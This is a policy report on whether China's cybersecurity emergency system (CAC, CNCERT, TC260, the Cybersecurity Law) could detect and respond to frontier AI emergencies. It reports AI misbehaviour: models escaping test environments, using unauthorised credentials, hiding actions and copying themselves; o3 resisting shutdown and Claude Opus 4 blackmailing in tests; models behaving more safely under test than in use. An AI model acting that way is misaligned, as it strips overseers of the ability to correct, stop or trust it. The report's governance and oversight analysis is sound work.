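# China's Cybersecurity Emergency System and Frontier AI Emergencies: What Fits and What Does Not

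## How China handles network emergencies, and what an AI emergency would be

China has a national system for emergencies on computer networks, such as a virus outbreak, a hack of a power company or the failure of a large data centre. Government bodies and companies monitor networks, and companies report incidents to the authorities. Officials grade each incident by severity, and the grade determines who responds and how. The system took its present shape in 2017, when the Cybersecurity Law came into force and the government published the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan. Since 2024 Chinese authorities have also called for early warning and emergency response for artificial intelligence, and much of that work has gone to the bodies that run the cyber system.

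### Who runs the system

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law gives it "overall coordination" of cybersecurity work, in the translation by Georgetown University's CSET (*Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026). The CAC is also a Communist Party office. *How China Sees AI Safety* (China Media Project, 2025) places it directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department and describes it as leading work on AI controls and standards. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require companies whose public services could sway opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release.

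CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, does the technical work, monitoring networks and coordinating responses under the CAC. Its role predates the Cybersecurity Law. In 2009 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms, issued rules on sharing security information (*互联网网络安全信息通报实施办法*) that entrusted CNCERT with collecting, analysing and publishing information on internet security.

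TC260 is the national committee that writes cybersecurity standards, including many for AI. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's most influential AI standards body. It has no police force and issues no fines, and many of its AI documents are guidance or recommended standards. In 2024, TC260 and CNCERT published the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of AI risks and remedies.

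The CAC coordinates several other agencies that have powers of their own. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, had a scheme for ranking networks by sensitivity a decade before the Cybersecurity Law, and the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2020) of a text on cybersecurity authorities describes a "core tension" between the two regimes. MIIT published its own emergency plan for public networks in November 2017. The office that coordinates responses under that plan answers to both the CAC and MIIT, according to a law firm's summary, CMS's *MIIT publishes the emergency response plan for cybersecurity incidents*.

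### Four phases and one plan

China manages network emergencies much as it manages floods and epidemics. The Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, and then watch for signs of trouble and issue early warnings. If an emergency happens, they respond and rescue people, and afterwards they restore and rebuild what it damaged. "Emergency response" in Chinese law therefore includes a good deal of work done before any emergency. Zhang and colleagues, who are mostly interested in prevention, compare it to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

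For networks, the Cybersecurity Law provides most of this. Prevention is mainly the responsibility of the network operator, meaning anyone who owns or manages a network or provides services through one. Article 27 requires every operator to have an emergency plan. Operators of critical information infrastructure (networks in sectors such as energy, finance and transport whose failure could severely endanger the country) must also hold regular drills and test their security at least once a year.

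The second phase begins when the risk of an incident rises, even if none has happened. Article 56 empowers provincial and higher authorities to gather information, estimate how likely an incident is and how far it would reach, and warn the public. Once an incident happens, Article 57 applies. Emergency plans start immediately, officials investigate, and operators must take technical measures to stop the harm from spreading. In extreme cases, the State Council, China's cabinet, can approve restrictions on network communications across a whole region. In the recovery phase, the operator restores service and reports on causes and lessons.

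The National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan turns these duties into a procedure. The CAC published it on 27 June 2017, after circulating it to governments at all levels in January, according to USITO's *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*. The plan lists seven types of incident: malicious programs; network attacks; the tampering, theft or loss of information; the spread of prohibited content; equipment failure; disasters; and other incidents (Ma 2017, *中央网信办发布《国家网络安全事件应急预案》*, China Daily). It grades each incident's severity as particularly major, major, relatively large or general.

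Local governments have written their own versions, which show the steps from detection to response more clearly than the national summary does. The contents list of the Sichuan city of Guangyuan's *广元市网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2022) follows the order of events. Officials monitor for threats, assess what they find and issue a red, orange, yellow or blue warning, with red the most serious. They act on the warning and lift it when the danger has passed. If an incident occurs, initial handling and a report come first, followed by a response at a level that suits the case, then an investigation and assessment. Cangxi County's *苍溪县网络安全事件应急预案（试行）* (2023), a plan one tier further down, sets out the principle behind the early steps: whoever is in charge is responsible, and whoever operates the network is responsible. The state's involvement above that level depends on the severity of the incident. Xinhua (2017)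 reported that, under the national plan, the authorities respond to serious incidents by setting up an emergency headquarters, monitoring around the clock and coordinating several departments. The plan also provides for punishing people who conceal incidents.

The system's designers had events like the ransomware outbreak of May 2017 fresh in mind. On 12 May a program began encrypting files on computers in some 150 countries and demanding $300 in bitcoin for their release. In China it hit the internal networks of universities and government offices and knocked out online payment at petrol stations. Yan Hanbing, a deputy head of operations at CNCERT, gave the figures in CCTV's television report *让互联网装上“安全网”* (2017). By midday on 13 May CNCERT had detected more than a million attacks and nearly ten thousand infected machines, and on 14 May it put the totals at over two million machines under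 attack and about 35,000 infected. The outbreak came from an outside attacker, its victims could easily see the damage, and CNCERT could measure its spread across the whole network as it happened.

### What counts as an incident

Operators must now apply the definition of a cybersecurity incident in the CAC's reporting rules, in force since 1 November 2025. China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*, defines it as an event that harms networks, information systems or the data in them, and that has an adverse effect on the country, society and economy. The 2017 plan's wording, as Ma reports it, is similar but mentions only adverse effects on society.

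An event must therefore both harm a system and have a negative effect on society. Suppose a company's test server crashes overnight, the engineers restore it by morning, and nobody outside the company ever hears of it. This falls outside the definition because it harmed a system but had no negative effect on society.

The 2017 plan's definition should also exclude the reverse case, in which society is harmed while every machine works properly. But the plan's "information content" type covers people who use a network to spread prohibited information, incite gatherings or stir up sensitive issues in ways that endanger national security or social stability, even if no computer is damaged. Cangxi's plan keeps this type on its list but refers such cases to a separate plan, which suggests that officials find it an odd fit. Still, Chinese planners have set a precedent by classing one harm that breaks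 no system as a cybersecurity incident.

The 2025 rules list human actions, attacks, flaws in hardware or software, and force majeure as causes, and state that the list is not complete. An event with no attacker can therefore qualify, and so, it seems, can one that an AI model causes by itself. If AI emergencies fall outside the definition, it will be because they don't meet the two conditions.

China's national plan for all emergencies, which the Party and the State Council reissued in February 2025, defines an emergency as a sudden event that "causes or may cause" serious social harm and that calls for emergency measures, according to the text in Xinhua's *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*. The cyber definition does not include "may cause", so the general plan has a lower bar in that respect. The general plan classes network security incidents as accidents, along with industrial and mining accidents,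 oil spills and nuclear accidents. It does not name AI in that class, though the list ends with "etc." Zhang and colleagues point to another passage, which lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the fields for "mass monitoring and prevention", and they infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. One item in a list is weak evidence for that inference, but it does bring AI into national emergency planning.

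### One word for safety and security

English speakers tend to keep AI safety and cybersecurity apart. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) says that safety concerns things that could be faulty in themselves, such as aircraft, while security usually implies an adversary. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. Cybersecurity is *wangluo anquan*, "network *anquan*". When *anquan* follows the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", the phrase can mean protecting an AI system from hackers, protecting people from the AI system, or both.

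Translators have to choose between "safety" and "security," and they choose differently. One TC260 document has reached English readers as the AI *Safety* Governance Framework, and another as guidelines on emergency response for the *security* of generative AI services. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) of a white paper on "AI security" from a leading Chinese think tank, the discussion of what the term means starts with Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and goes on to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. All three men worried about what machines might do to people, which would surprise an English reader who expected a discussion of firewalls.

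This is part of why giving AI emergencies to the cyber authorities looks natural in China. AI *anquan* seems like a new branch of work that the CAC, CNCERT and TC260 already do, and the law now reflects this. Since January 2026, Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law has committed the state to strengthening risk monitoring and assessment for AI. The word also has a third sense, political control of information, which affects where officials put their effort. China Media Project argues that, by the standards of freer societies, key parts of what the Chinese state means by AI safety are themselves unsafe. Zhang and colleagues, who are much more hopeful about the Chinese system, also find that its AI rules so far aim mainly at harmful content and security problems, and much less at catastrophes. The shared word is also no evidence that methods for catching an intruder will catch a disobedient model.

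### Four kinds of AI emergency

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage. That is reasonable for a catastrophe, but a warning system has to work on events that have not reached that threshold. More broadly, an AI emergency is an event in which a frontier AI system causes serious harm, or comes close enough to it that someone has to act at once. A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose models, or an agent built on one. An agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human help. Most AI emergencies would fall into four kinds.

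The most familiar kind of AI emergency is an attack on an AI service. An outsider breaks into the company that runs a model and steals the model, shuts it down, or plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave as the attacker wants. The target might be a model that answers customers for several banks. The developer is a victim, and the event looks much like any other intrusion. TC260's emergency guidelines for generative AI include both tampering and backdoors.

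A person can misuse a working model without breaking into any system, by getting its help with something harmful, such as writing malware, running a fraud or making a pathogen. Chinese institutions have begun to measure how much current models help people who lack the skills themselves. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One concern was how often non-professionals could get complete attack code from the models. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see the requests and cut the user off. OpenAI has caught scams, influence operations and malware campaigns this way. The harm may appear far from any network, for instance in a hospital.

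The central case in this report is a model that acts against its instructions or limits inside its developer's systems, during training, testing or internal use, without an outside attacker causing it. It might escape a closed test environment, use passwords that nobody gave it, or hide what it has done. The worst version is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop the system. Zhang and colleagues describe an AI that evades its creators, gathers resources and copies itself. A milder version might end as a near miss, an event that could have done serious harm but did not. In either case, the first evidence is likely to be in test results, logs of the agent's actions and traces of its reasoning, which nobody outside the company has.

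In early 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments, provided a small public example of the behaviour, though in a different setting. CNCERT warned that it could misread a user's instructions and delete emails or core production data. The danger arose on users' own machines, where the owner of the lost data would at least notice.

The last kind of AI emergency is an open-weight model causing harm outside anyone's control. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, and run or alter it on their own hardware. The developer cannot recall the copies, repair them or see how people use them. Someone may strip out the safeguards and use a copy for an attack, or an agent built on a copy may go wrong with no company monitoring it. This differs from ordinary misuse because no provider stands between the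 user and the model, so a regulator has no one it can order to switch it off. The problem is especially pressing for China. Carnegie Endowment notes that the 2025 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework pays much more attention to open-source models because Chinese developers have released so many.

Real events will blur these categories. A thief who steals a model and posts it online turns an attack on a service into an open-weight problem, and a model that misbehaves in a test may end up attacking someone else's network. The categories differ in who can notice the trouble and who can stop it.

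The question is whether a system China built for network emergencies would notice each of these four, warn in time, grade it sensibly, tell the right people and help end it. Zhang and colleagues think China's emergency management gives AI governance a foundation to build on, and China does have laws, drills and a chain of command that a new AI agency would need years to acquire. Whether those apply to a model that goes wrong on its developer's own servers, with no intruder and perhaps no visible damage, depends on the details of each stage.

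## What Chinese authorities have proposed for AI early warning

Since September 2024, Chinese leaders, legislators and standards writers have produced about ten texts that deal with early warning or emergency response for AI. The more authoritative texts tend to be less detailed. Xi Jinping asked for a warning system in a single sentence, the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI risk monitoring in a few words, and the step-by-step proposals are in technical guidance that no company has to follow.

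### Requests from the leadership

Xi made his request in April 2025 at a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top two dozen officials. In the translation by Zhang and colleagues, he wanted China to "establish systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" so that AI stays safe, reliable and controllable. Officials treat such remarks as instructions, and an agency could carry out each of these tasks. But in that sentence Xi didn't name an agency or say whether he meant new systems or existing ones. Later the State Council published a white paper on national security that promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for new technologies such as AI. The cyber system has four severity grades, but China also handles floods and epidemics in tiers, so the phrase doesn't imply a role for the CAC in particular.

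In July 2026 Xi returned to the subject at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should watch both its intrinsic and its derivative risks, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), in the Party newspaper Global Times, instead emphasizes his wish for "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide the technology. Neither article reports Xi explaining how officials would detect that humans were losing control.

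The National Emergency Response Plan, which lists AI security under "mass monitoring and prevention", came out in February 2025, two months before Xi's request. Zhang and colleagues report that network data security has its own entry on the same list, so the planners apparently see AI as a hazard separate from cybersecurity.

Mass monitoring is an odd way to detect a model misbehaving inside its developer's systems, because it depends on many people being able to notice signs such as a crack in a hillside or a run of fevers in a village. Users could notice that a public chatbot had started giving out dangerous instructions, but nobody outside the company could notice a model deceiving its testers. The plan mainly directs government bodies, and listing AI in it does not set up any monitoring. The listing may still have some effect, because cities and counties base their own plans on the national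 one and could copy the AI entry.

The most concrete recent warning from a senior official concerns foreign models. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, China's intelligence and counter-espionage agency, wrote that advanced American systems could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure. As The Straits Times reports, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and called for a comprehensive strengthening of AI security. In this kind of attack, an outside adversary would reach Chinese power companies and banks over the network. CNCERT already deals with such attacks, so the cybersecurity emergency system is the obvious place to start for Chen's scenario. The reported parts of his article do not cover a Chinese model going wrong inside a Chinese company.

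Two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun did speak of AI "getting out of control" when journalists asked him about warnings from American researchers. ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026) quotes him as wanting countries to strengthen safeguards promptly. He proposed no mechanism beyond a larger role for the United Nations.

### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

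Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, the only statute among these texts, lists AI risk monitoring and assessment as one of the state's tasks, along with supporting research, building computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening safety supervision.

Each article behind the cyber warning system requires or allows someone in particular to act, such as an operator drawing up its emergency plan or a provincial authority warning the public. Article 20, by contrast, leaves everything to "the state". It does not assign the monitoring to any agency, define what to monitor, or set a point at which anyone must raise an alarm.

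If a Chinese developer finds during testing that a model has copied its own files to a machine it had no permission to use, Article 20 does not oblige the company to tell anyone. Any duty to report would have to come from another rule.

Article 20 may matter more for its place in the Cybersecurity Law than for its content. The CAC coordinates cybersecurity work under that law, so it has a good claim to AI risk monitoring as well. Chinese statutes often state an aim and leave regulators to set the duties later, and the CAC could cite Article 20 if it writes AI monitoring rules. A broader AI law could assign this responsibility differently, but it looks some way off. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI affairs, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was accelerating its research into such legislation, according to The Straits Times.

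### The emergency clause in the first Framework

The fullest early proposal is in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published in September 2024. That was seven months before Xi spoke, so the cyber bodies had started thinking about AI emergencies without his instruction.

Clause 5.7 covers information sharing and emergency response. In it, TC260 proposes continuously tracking and analysing "security vulnerabilities, defects, risks, threats, and safety incidents" in AI technologies, products and services. It also proposes a channel through which companies that build and run AI systems can report risks and threats and learn of those that others have found. Finally, it calls for "an emergency response mechanism for AI safety and security incidents", with written plans and drills, to handle dangers quickly when they appear.

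CNCERT collects reports of software flaws, passes them to those who need them, and helps contain the damage from attacks. Clause 5.7 proposes the same routine for AI but does not assign it to CNCERT. The "we" in the clause could mean the CAC, a new agency or the industry as a whole, and the clause does not mention using the existing cyber channels.

The Framework also has guidelines for particular groups. Service providers should "promptly report safety and security incidents and vulnerabilities" found in the operation of an AI system to the competent authorities. Developers should test models regularly, use closed simulations known as sandboxes, and write detailed reports that analyse safety problems and propose improvements. A warning system for misbehaving models would need those reports, but the guidelines do not tell developers to send them to anyone. At the many Chinese companies that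 both train a model and offer it to the public, a failure in the public service would fall under the reporting guideline, but a failure in a training run or an internal test probably would not.

TC260's first Framework anticipated loss of control. It lists as an ethical risk, alongside discrimination and upheaval in the job market, the possibility that AI will one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take control from humans. Under the matching countermeasure, AI systems in key sectors should have "high-efficient emergency management and control measures". These sectors are government departments, critical infrastructure and fields that directly affect public safety and health. The countermeasure would not cover an unreleased model on its developer's servers, because the model is not in use in any of these sectors.

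A table at the end of the Framework pairs each group of risks with measures for governing them. TC260 pairs information sharing and emergency response with backdoors, insecure computing infrastructure and broken supply chains. For loss of control, it lists different measures, including grading of applications, training of specialists, public education and international cooperation. This suggests that in 2024 TC260 connected emergency response mostly with the kinds of trouble that cyber agencies already handled, though the table is limited evidence because clause 5.7 refers to AI incidents in general.

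Another clause comes closer to what a warning system for frontier models would need. TC260 proposes to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold," which it does not specify, and to require safety protection for them at every stage, including research and testing. With a register, the authorities would at least know which companies had dangerous models.

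### Framework 2.0 and Framework 3.0

CNCERT had a bigger role in the framework's second edition, released in September 2025. According to the CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CNCERT organised the AI institutes, research bodies and companies that wrote the document. Alibaba and Huawei are among those thanked in the acknowledgments, according to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025).

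The second edition has much more on loss of control. It describes a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, after which an AI gathers resources, copies itself and seeks power. It also adds "preventing loss of control" to the governing principles. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix on trustworthy AI recommends a human control system at critical stages, so that people make the final decision, and "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Geopolitechs counts more than thirty safety measures across a model's life, including being able to return to an earlier version during development and keeping logs during operation. It also lists shared risk databases among the governance measures.

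Circuit breakers and version rollbacks are useful in the third phase of an emergency, the response. They do little for the second phase, early warning, because someone must already know there is a reason to use them. Logs and risk databases could help with warning if the people who see a problem in the logs record it in a database that others can read. A few passages also suggest that countries share information about AI threats.

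The drafters also introduced five levels of AI risk, from low to extremely serious. An AI system's level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025). These levels are easy to confuse with the four severity grades for cybersecurity incidents, but they describe a system before anything has happened, so a company could know its model's risk level without knowing how serious a given failure was.

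The third edition appeared on 14 September 2026, again at the opening of the annual cybersecurity week. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says that TC260 compiled it under the CAC's guidance with the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a CAC centre for data and technology. It does not name CNCERT, the emergency response centre. The list is open-ended, so the omission may mean nothing, but CNCERT evidently no longer has the prominence that the CAC gave it a year earlier.

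The most detailed description of the new edition is a Korean commentary, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. It describes an appendix on managing agents from creation to retirement. Each agent gets a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, and a person approves its high-risk actions. When the company retires an agent, staff revoke its passwords and end any processes still running. These controls could also help with early warning, because software can detect an attempt to exceed an agent's permissions and investigators can tell which agent made it. The edition also analyses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations and refused orders to shut down.

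Commentators have described each new edition of the Framework as more practical than the last. Geopolitechs called the first a declaration and the second an instruction manual. A year later, OhmyNews compared the first two to a map and its legend, and called the third a working manual. All three consist of recommendations, though recommendations in China can quickly become requirements. Sheehan and Singer note that TC260 published a draft system of AI safety standards four months after the first Framework, and that standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect by October 2025. They expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does with its equivalent.

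### Rules for agents

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued joint opinions on AI agents. Such opinions are policy documents that set out priorities for officials and what regulators expect of companies, but they do not normally carry penalties of their own. According to The Straits Times, developers are to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users are to keep the final say over agents' autonomous decisions.

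The security risks identified in the opinions include data poisoning (planting harmful material in the data a model learns from), manipulation of algorithms, system vulnerabilities and "operational loss of control". A network security officer would know how to think about the first three. Operational loss of control can occur without an intruder or a software flaw, so its inclusion is the closest a Chinese policy document has come to this report's central case.

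Discovery, intervention, blocking and recovery cover nearly the whole course of an emergency, but the developer performs all of them. In the cyber system, the operator must also involve the authorities when an incident is serious enough. The Straits Times reports no similar step for agents, although Chinese standards do let developers commission outside safety assessments, which would let at least one other organisation see the problem. Drafters are also writing a mandatory safety standard for agents that could require companies to do what the opinions only encourage.

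The existing standards vary in the same way. The prefix GB marks a mandatory national standard, GB/T a recommended one and GB/Z a guidance document. The 2025 security standard for generative AI services is a GB/T. Zhang and colleagues note that it covers 31 categories of risk and calls for providers to set up mechanisms for responding rapidly to emergencies. The standard on agent identity, which OhmyNews mentions, is a GB/Z.

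### What the texts establish and what commentators infer

These texts clearly show that Chinese officials regard loss of control as a possibility worth planning for. The leadership has asked for monitoring, warning and emergency response, and cyber bodies have written most of the detail. It is much less clear whether China has decided to run AI emergencies through the cyber system. Clause 5.7 of the first Framework describes functions without assigning them, and neither Article 20 nor Xi's April 2025 remark mentions CNCERT. The closest text to an explicit proposal is TC260's emergency guide for generative AI, which takes its incident categories from a cybersecurity standard.

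Geopolitechs offers a simpler explanation for the cyber bodies' prominence. Since its rules on generative AI, the CAC has not rushed to issue new binding law, and annual updates of the Framework maintain its influence through a committee with strong technical staff. On this reading, the documents resemble cybersecurity policy because of who was available to write them, and they may be little guide to who would respond in an emergency.

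Organisations outside the CAC also work on AI safety. In 2025, MIIT's own AI standards committee published a plan for AI safety standards in industry. A state-backed industry alliance and a research institute produced the voluntary safety commitments that 22 Chinese AI companies have signed. Eighteen companies have since disclosed how they carry out those commitments, and some describe their emergency response arrangements.

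"Loss of control" also has more than one meaning in these documents. In the first Framework, it sometimes refers to a self-driving car or a diagnostic system that fails because of misuse or an attack. The second Framework has a passage, which China Daily (2025) quotes at length, on loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The concern there is that terrorists could extract this knowledge from a model that does what they ask. Only some of the passages are about a model that escapes its operators' control, so counting the phrase would overstate Chinese attention to misbehaving models.

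Experts have interpreted Framework 2.0 more strongly. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy considerations, according to Sheehan and Singer. The CAC's website carried another expert's view that the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Such articles often reflect what the drafters intended, and their appearance on an official site is a sign of approval, but they don't change what companies must do. Zhang and colleagues see a "broad consensus" that China should prepare for AI emergencies. They cite, among other evidence, a September 2024 statement in which scientists such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan urged governments to create institutions for emergency preparedness. This suggests the scientists thought such institutions did not yet exist.

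### The case for building on the cyber system

The best reason to use the cyber system for AI is that it already exists. CNCERT has staff who monitor networks around the clock, and in May 2017 they were able to quantify the ransomware outbreak within a day. The system already has plans and drills, and local governments know whom to call. A new AI agency would have to recruit people, write procedures and win companies' trust, and it might face its first emergency before it had finished.

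The Cybersecurity Law already gives officials the power to investigate, warn the public and make operators contain the harm. An AI agency would need a new law to get similar powers, and China is still researching one. If a rogue AI agent started attacking outside networks next month, officials in the cyber system would have the authority to act.

Zhang and colleagues make a broader version of the case. Since the early 2000s, China has managed emergencies under "One Plan, Three Systems", an emergency plan supported by systems of institutions, working procedures and law. They argue that this approach defines responsibilities clearly, lets the state move resources fast and obliges people to prepare in advance. It has also coped with emergencies as technically different as natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics, so it could perhaps be extended to AI. However, their argument is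 for the national emergency system as a whole, and the cyber system is only one part of that. China uses the same four phases for epidemics and earthquakes but assigns different specialists to each.

The cyber bodies have some of the right specialists and contacts. TC260 brought together 26 research institutes, universities and companies for Framework 3.0, according to OhmyNews, so AI developers already work with the people who would write the emergency procedures. Many possible AI incidents, such as the theft of a model, are also ordinary cybersecurity incidents. For these, a separate AI agency would duplicate CNCERT's work, and each agency might assume the other was handling the problem.

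Most of these advantages, such as powers to contain an incident, a chain of command and practised drills, help only once officials know that something is wrong. CNCERT's monitoring is the exception, but its value for AI depends on how much of a model's misbehaviour would be visible on the network.

### An objection from a government research institute

The sharpest official doubts come from a January 2026 report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT. According to its foreword, AI risks arise in more varied places than traditional network and data security risks, defences are still experimental, testing is harder, and "traditional management mechanisms" are difficult to adapt.

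Much of CAICT's argument concerns uncertainty about what a model can do. Traditional network defence deals with known vulnerabilities, which people find and patch. CAICT writes that the limits of a large model's abilities are unclear and change quickly. New abilities can appear as models grow, and developers can neither reliably predict them nor precisely control how far they go. The resulting failures include bad judgment by the model, a breakdown in its alignment with human values and loss of control. CAICT concludes that the static approach of traditional security no longer works and that neither fixed standards nor repairs after the event can contain such problems.

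AI failures are also hard to reproduce because they depend heavily on the setting, and this is a serious problem for any scheme that shares threat information. Ransomware behaves in much the same way on every machine, so an emergency centre can study one copy and tell everyone else what to block. Readers can do far less with a notice that a model tried to avoid being shut down in one test with one set of instructions.

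CAICT cites published experiments as examples. Researchers at Palisade Research explicitly told OpenAI's o3 model that it could be shut down, and it still resisted in 7 out of 100 trials. In a test where it faced replacement, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 84 per cent of runs. The researchers designed these situations to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often it would occur in normal use. A more troubling finding for early warning is that some models, especially large reasoning models and agents with memory, behave more safely under test than in real use. If so, even a company that honestly reports all its test results may leave the authorities thinking its models are safer than they are.

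CAICT doubts that companies' existing systems for managing information, network and data security will fit AI. Data security rules, for instance, often do not cover where training data came from or how the company cleaned it. A single business department is usually responsible for AI safety and has to coordinate engineers, researchers and lawyers across a large company. In an emergency, a researcher who notices something strange in an agent's logs may have no contact with the office that reports network incidents.

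These are real difficulties, but CAICT is writing about companies and does not assess CNCERT or the national emergency plan. It is also recommending its own framework, which gives it a reason to stress the failings of older methods. Its criticism of static defences is less damaging to an emergency system than it sounds. Countries set up emergency response because defences fail, and if AI defences fail more often, they need a good response more.

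CAICT borrows heavily from cybersecurity. For new power plants and coal-chemical projects, it describes AI modules that detect anomalies during operation and link to the existing security systems for industrial controls. It advises companies to build monitoring platforms for early discovery, early warning and early handling, and it runs a database of AI vulnerabilities to which security firms and independent hackers can contribute. It says companies across the industry have no shared way to exchange risk information and no agreed process for finding, reporting, assessing and repairing risks, so some risks keep spreading. CNCERT has been responsible for circulating this kind of information for networks since 2009.

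## What network monitoring can and cannot see of an AI system

CNCERT detects trouble mainly by monitoring network traffic and taking reports from network operators, which works reasonably well for network attacks. Some AI emergencies would show up in the same way, but a model that misbehaved inside its developer's systems mostly would not, at least until it reached someone else's computer.

### How network detection works

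Flow records are the easiest evidence to collect. When two computers exchange data, the routers between them can log both addresses, the time and the number of bytes, much as a phone bill lists calls but not what was said. In 2021 a study group at Japan's communications ministry drafted conclusions on how telecom companies could routinely analyse these records to find machines that probably control networks of infected computers. The draft discusses the secrecy of communications first, because even a list of who contacted whom is sensitive.

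Domain lookups are nearly as easy to monitor. Before a computer can open a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system, or DNS. QiAnXin, a Chinese security company that sells national monitoring systems, recommends starting with these lookups because they accompany almost every internet transaction and make up a tiny fraction of the traffic. The technical point is sound, though the company has a commercial interest in making it. APNIC's *Skidmap and malicious DNS data mining* (2021) names two techniques that analysts can detect from lookups with little other data: malware generating long lists of domain names and trying them until one works, and attackers repeatedly changing which machine a single name points to. Other malware is harder to find this way because its traces in DNS vary greatly with its purpose and environment.

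Analysts also collect copies of malicious programs from infected machines or from honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attacks. They take a sample apart to find its digital fingerprint and the addresses it contacts. They also use vulnerability reports, which can arrive before anyone has exploited the flaw. The national vulnerability database that CNCERT runs received 2,857 reports in December 2021, 838 of them high-risk, according to CNCERT's monthly threat report (2021).

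Much of CNCERT's other information comes from people's reports. MIIT's 2009 rules told telecom operators to report unusual traffic, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a target until it stops working), hijacked routes and the spread of malicious code on their networks. Companies that host other people's servers had to report machines that carried malware or were being used for attacks, and domain registries had to report suspicious registrations. Copies of urgent reports went to CNCERT. It also receives reports from the public and from foreign partners. In December 2021 it received 10,166 incident reports by email, hotline, website and fax, 49 of them from abroad.

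Software then compares the collected data with what analysts already know. The simplest method uses signatures, which are lists of addresses, domains and file fingerprints that belong to known attackers. If an office computer contacts a server on the list, it almost certainly has a problem. Software can also learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it, such as a printer sending gigabytes abroad at three in the morning. This can catch attacks nobody has seen before, but it also flags a lot of harmless oddities.

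Analysts can learn a lot from network traffic without reading any messages. In 2022, CNCERT and the security company 360 found a botnet, a group of infected machines that take orders from an attacker. The botnet, which they named Fodcha, encrypted its traffic, but analysts could still count the infected machines because they used the same control domain, folded.in. The joint report, published by 360's research laboratory, 360 Netlab, gives a peak of 15,000 active machines a day in China and 62,000 infections in all between 29 March and 10 April. It also breaks them down by province and telecom operator, with about 60 per cent on China Unicom's network.

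A match alone does not produce a warning. CNCERT's staff review events daily and select the important ones by how far they reach, whether they are still active and who the affected users are. Under the 2009 rules, a warning concerns either a threat that has not yet caused harm or a lesson from past incidents that did. Whoever submits a warning describes the threat, the likely victims, the possible damage and the recommended measures. CNCERT then tracks and analyses it, MIIT can call in experts, and the affected organisations or the public get a notice with one of the four warning colours.

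In an emergency these steps overlap. According to *Cyber Attacks and Countermeasures* (Zhao, 2018), a presentation by a CNCERT employee, CNCERT found the May 2017 ransomware spreading on a large scale at 20:20 on 12 May. The next day it had security companies analysing samples and building defensive tools, and it issued a public announcement. By 15:00 on 14 May, less than 43 hours after finding the ransomware spreading, it had published a manual for dealing with it.

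CNCERT's statistics indicate what this machinery can detect. The December 2021 report counts about 3.19 million infected addresses in China, 42,895 servers controlling infected machines, 4,534 altered websites and 1,706 websites with backdoors, all of which are on a network. MIIT's 2017 measures on network threats are similarly limited to malicious addresses and programs, security weaknesses and incidents that exist or spread "on the public internet", so they don't cover a model on a company's closed servers.

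Chinese researchers have proposed wider approaches to early warning. *Construction of Strategic Early-Warning System in Cyberspace* (2021) lists earlier methods based on statistics of past intrusions, on strategic intelligence and on combining many kinds of data. Statistics of past intrusions help little when a model does something new. Combining data is more promising, and according to the paper the United States has a system that collects data from servers as well as global network traffic. In principle, a warning system could therefore collect data inside companies, but it would need access that traffic sensors do not provide.

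### What CNCERT caught in OpenClaw

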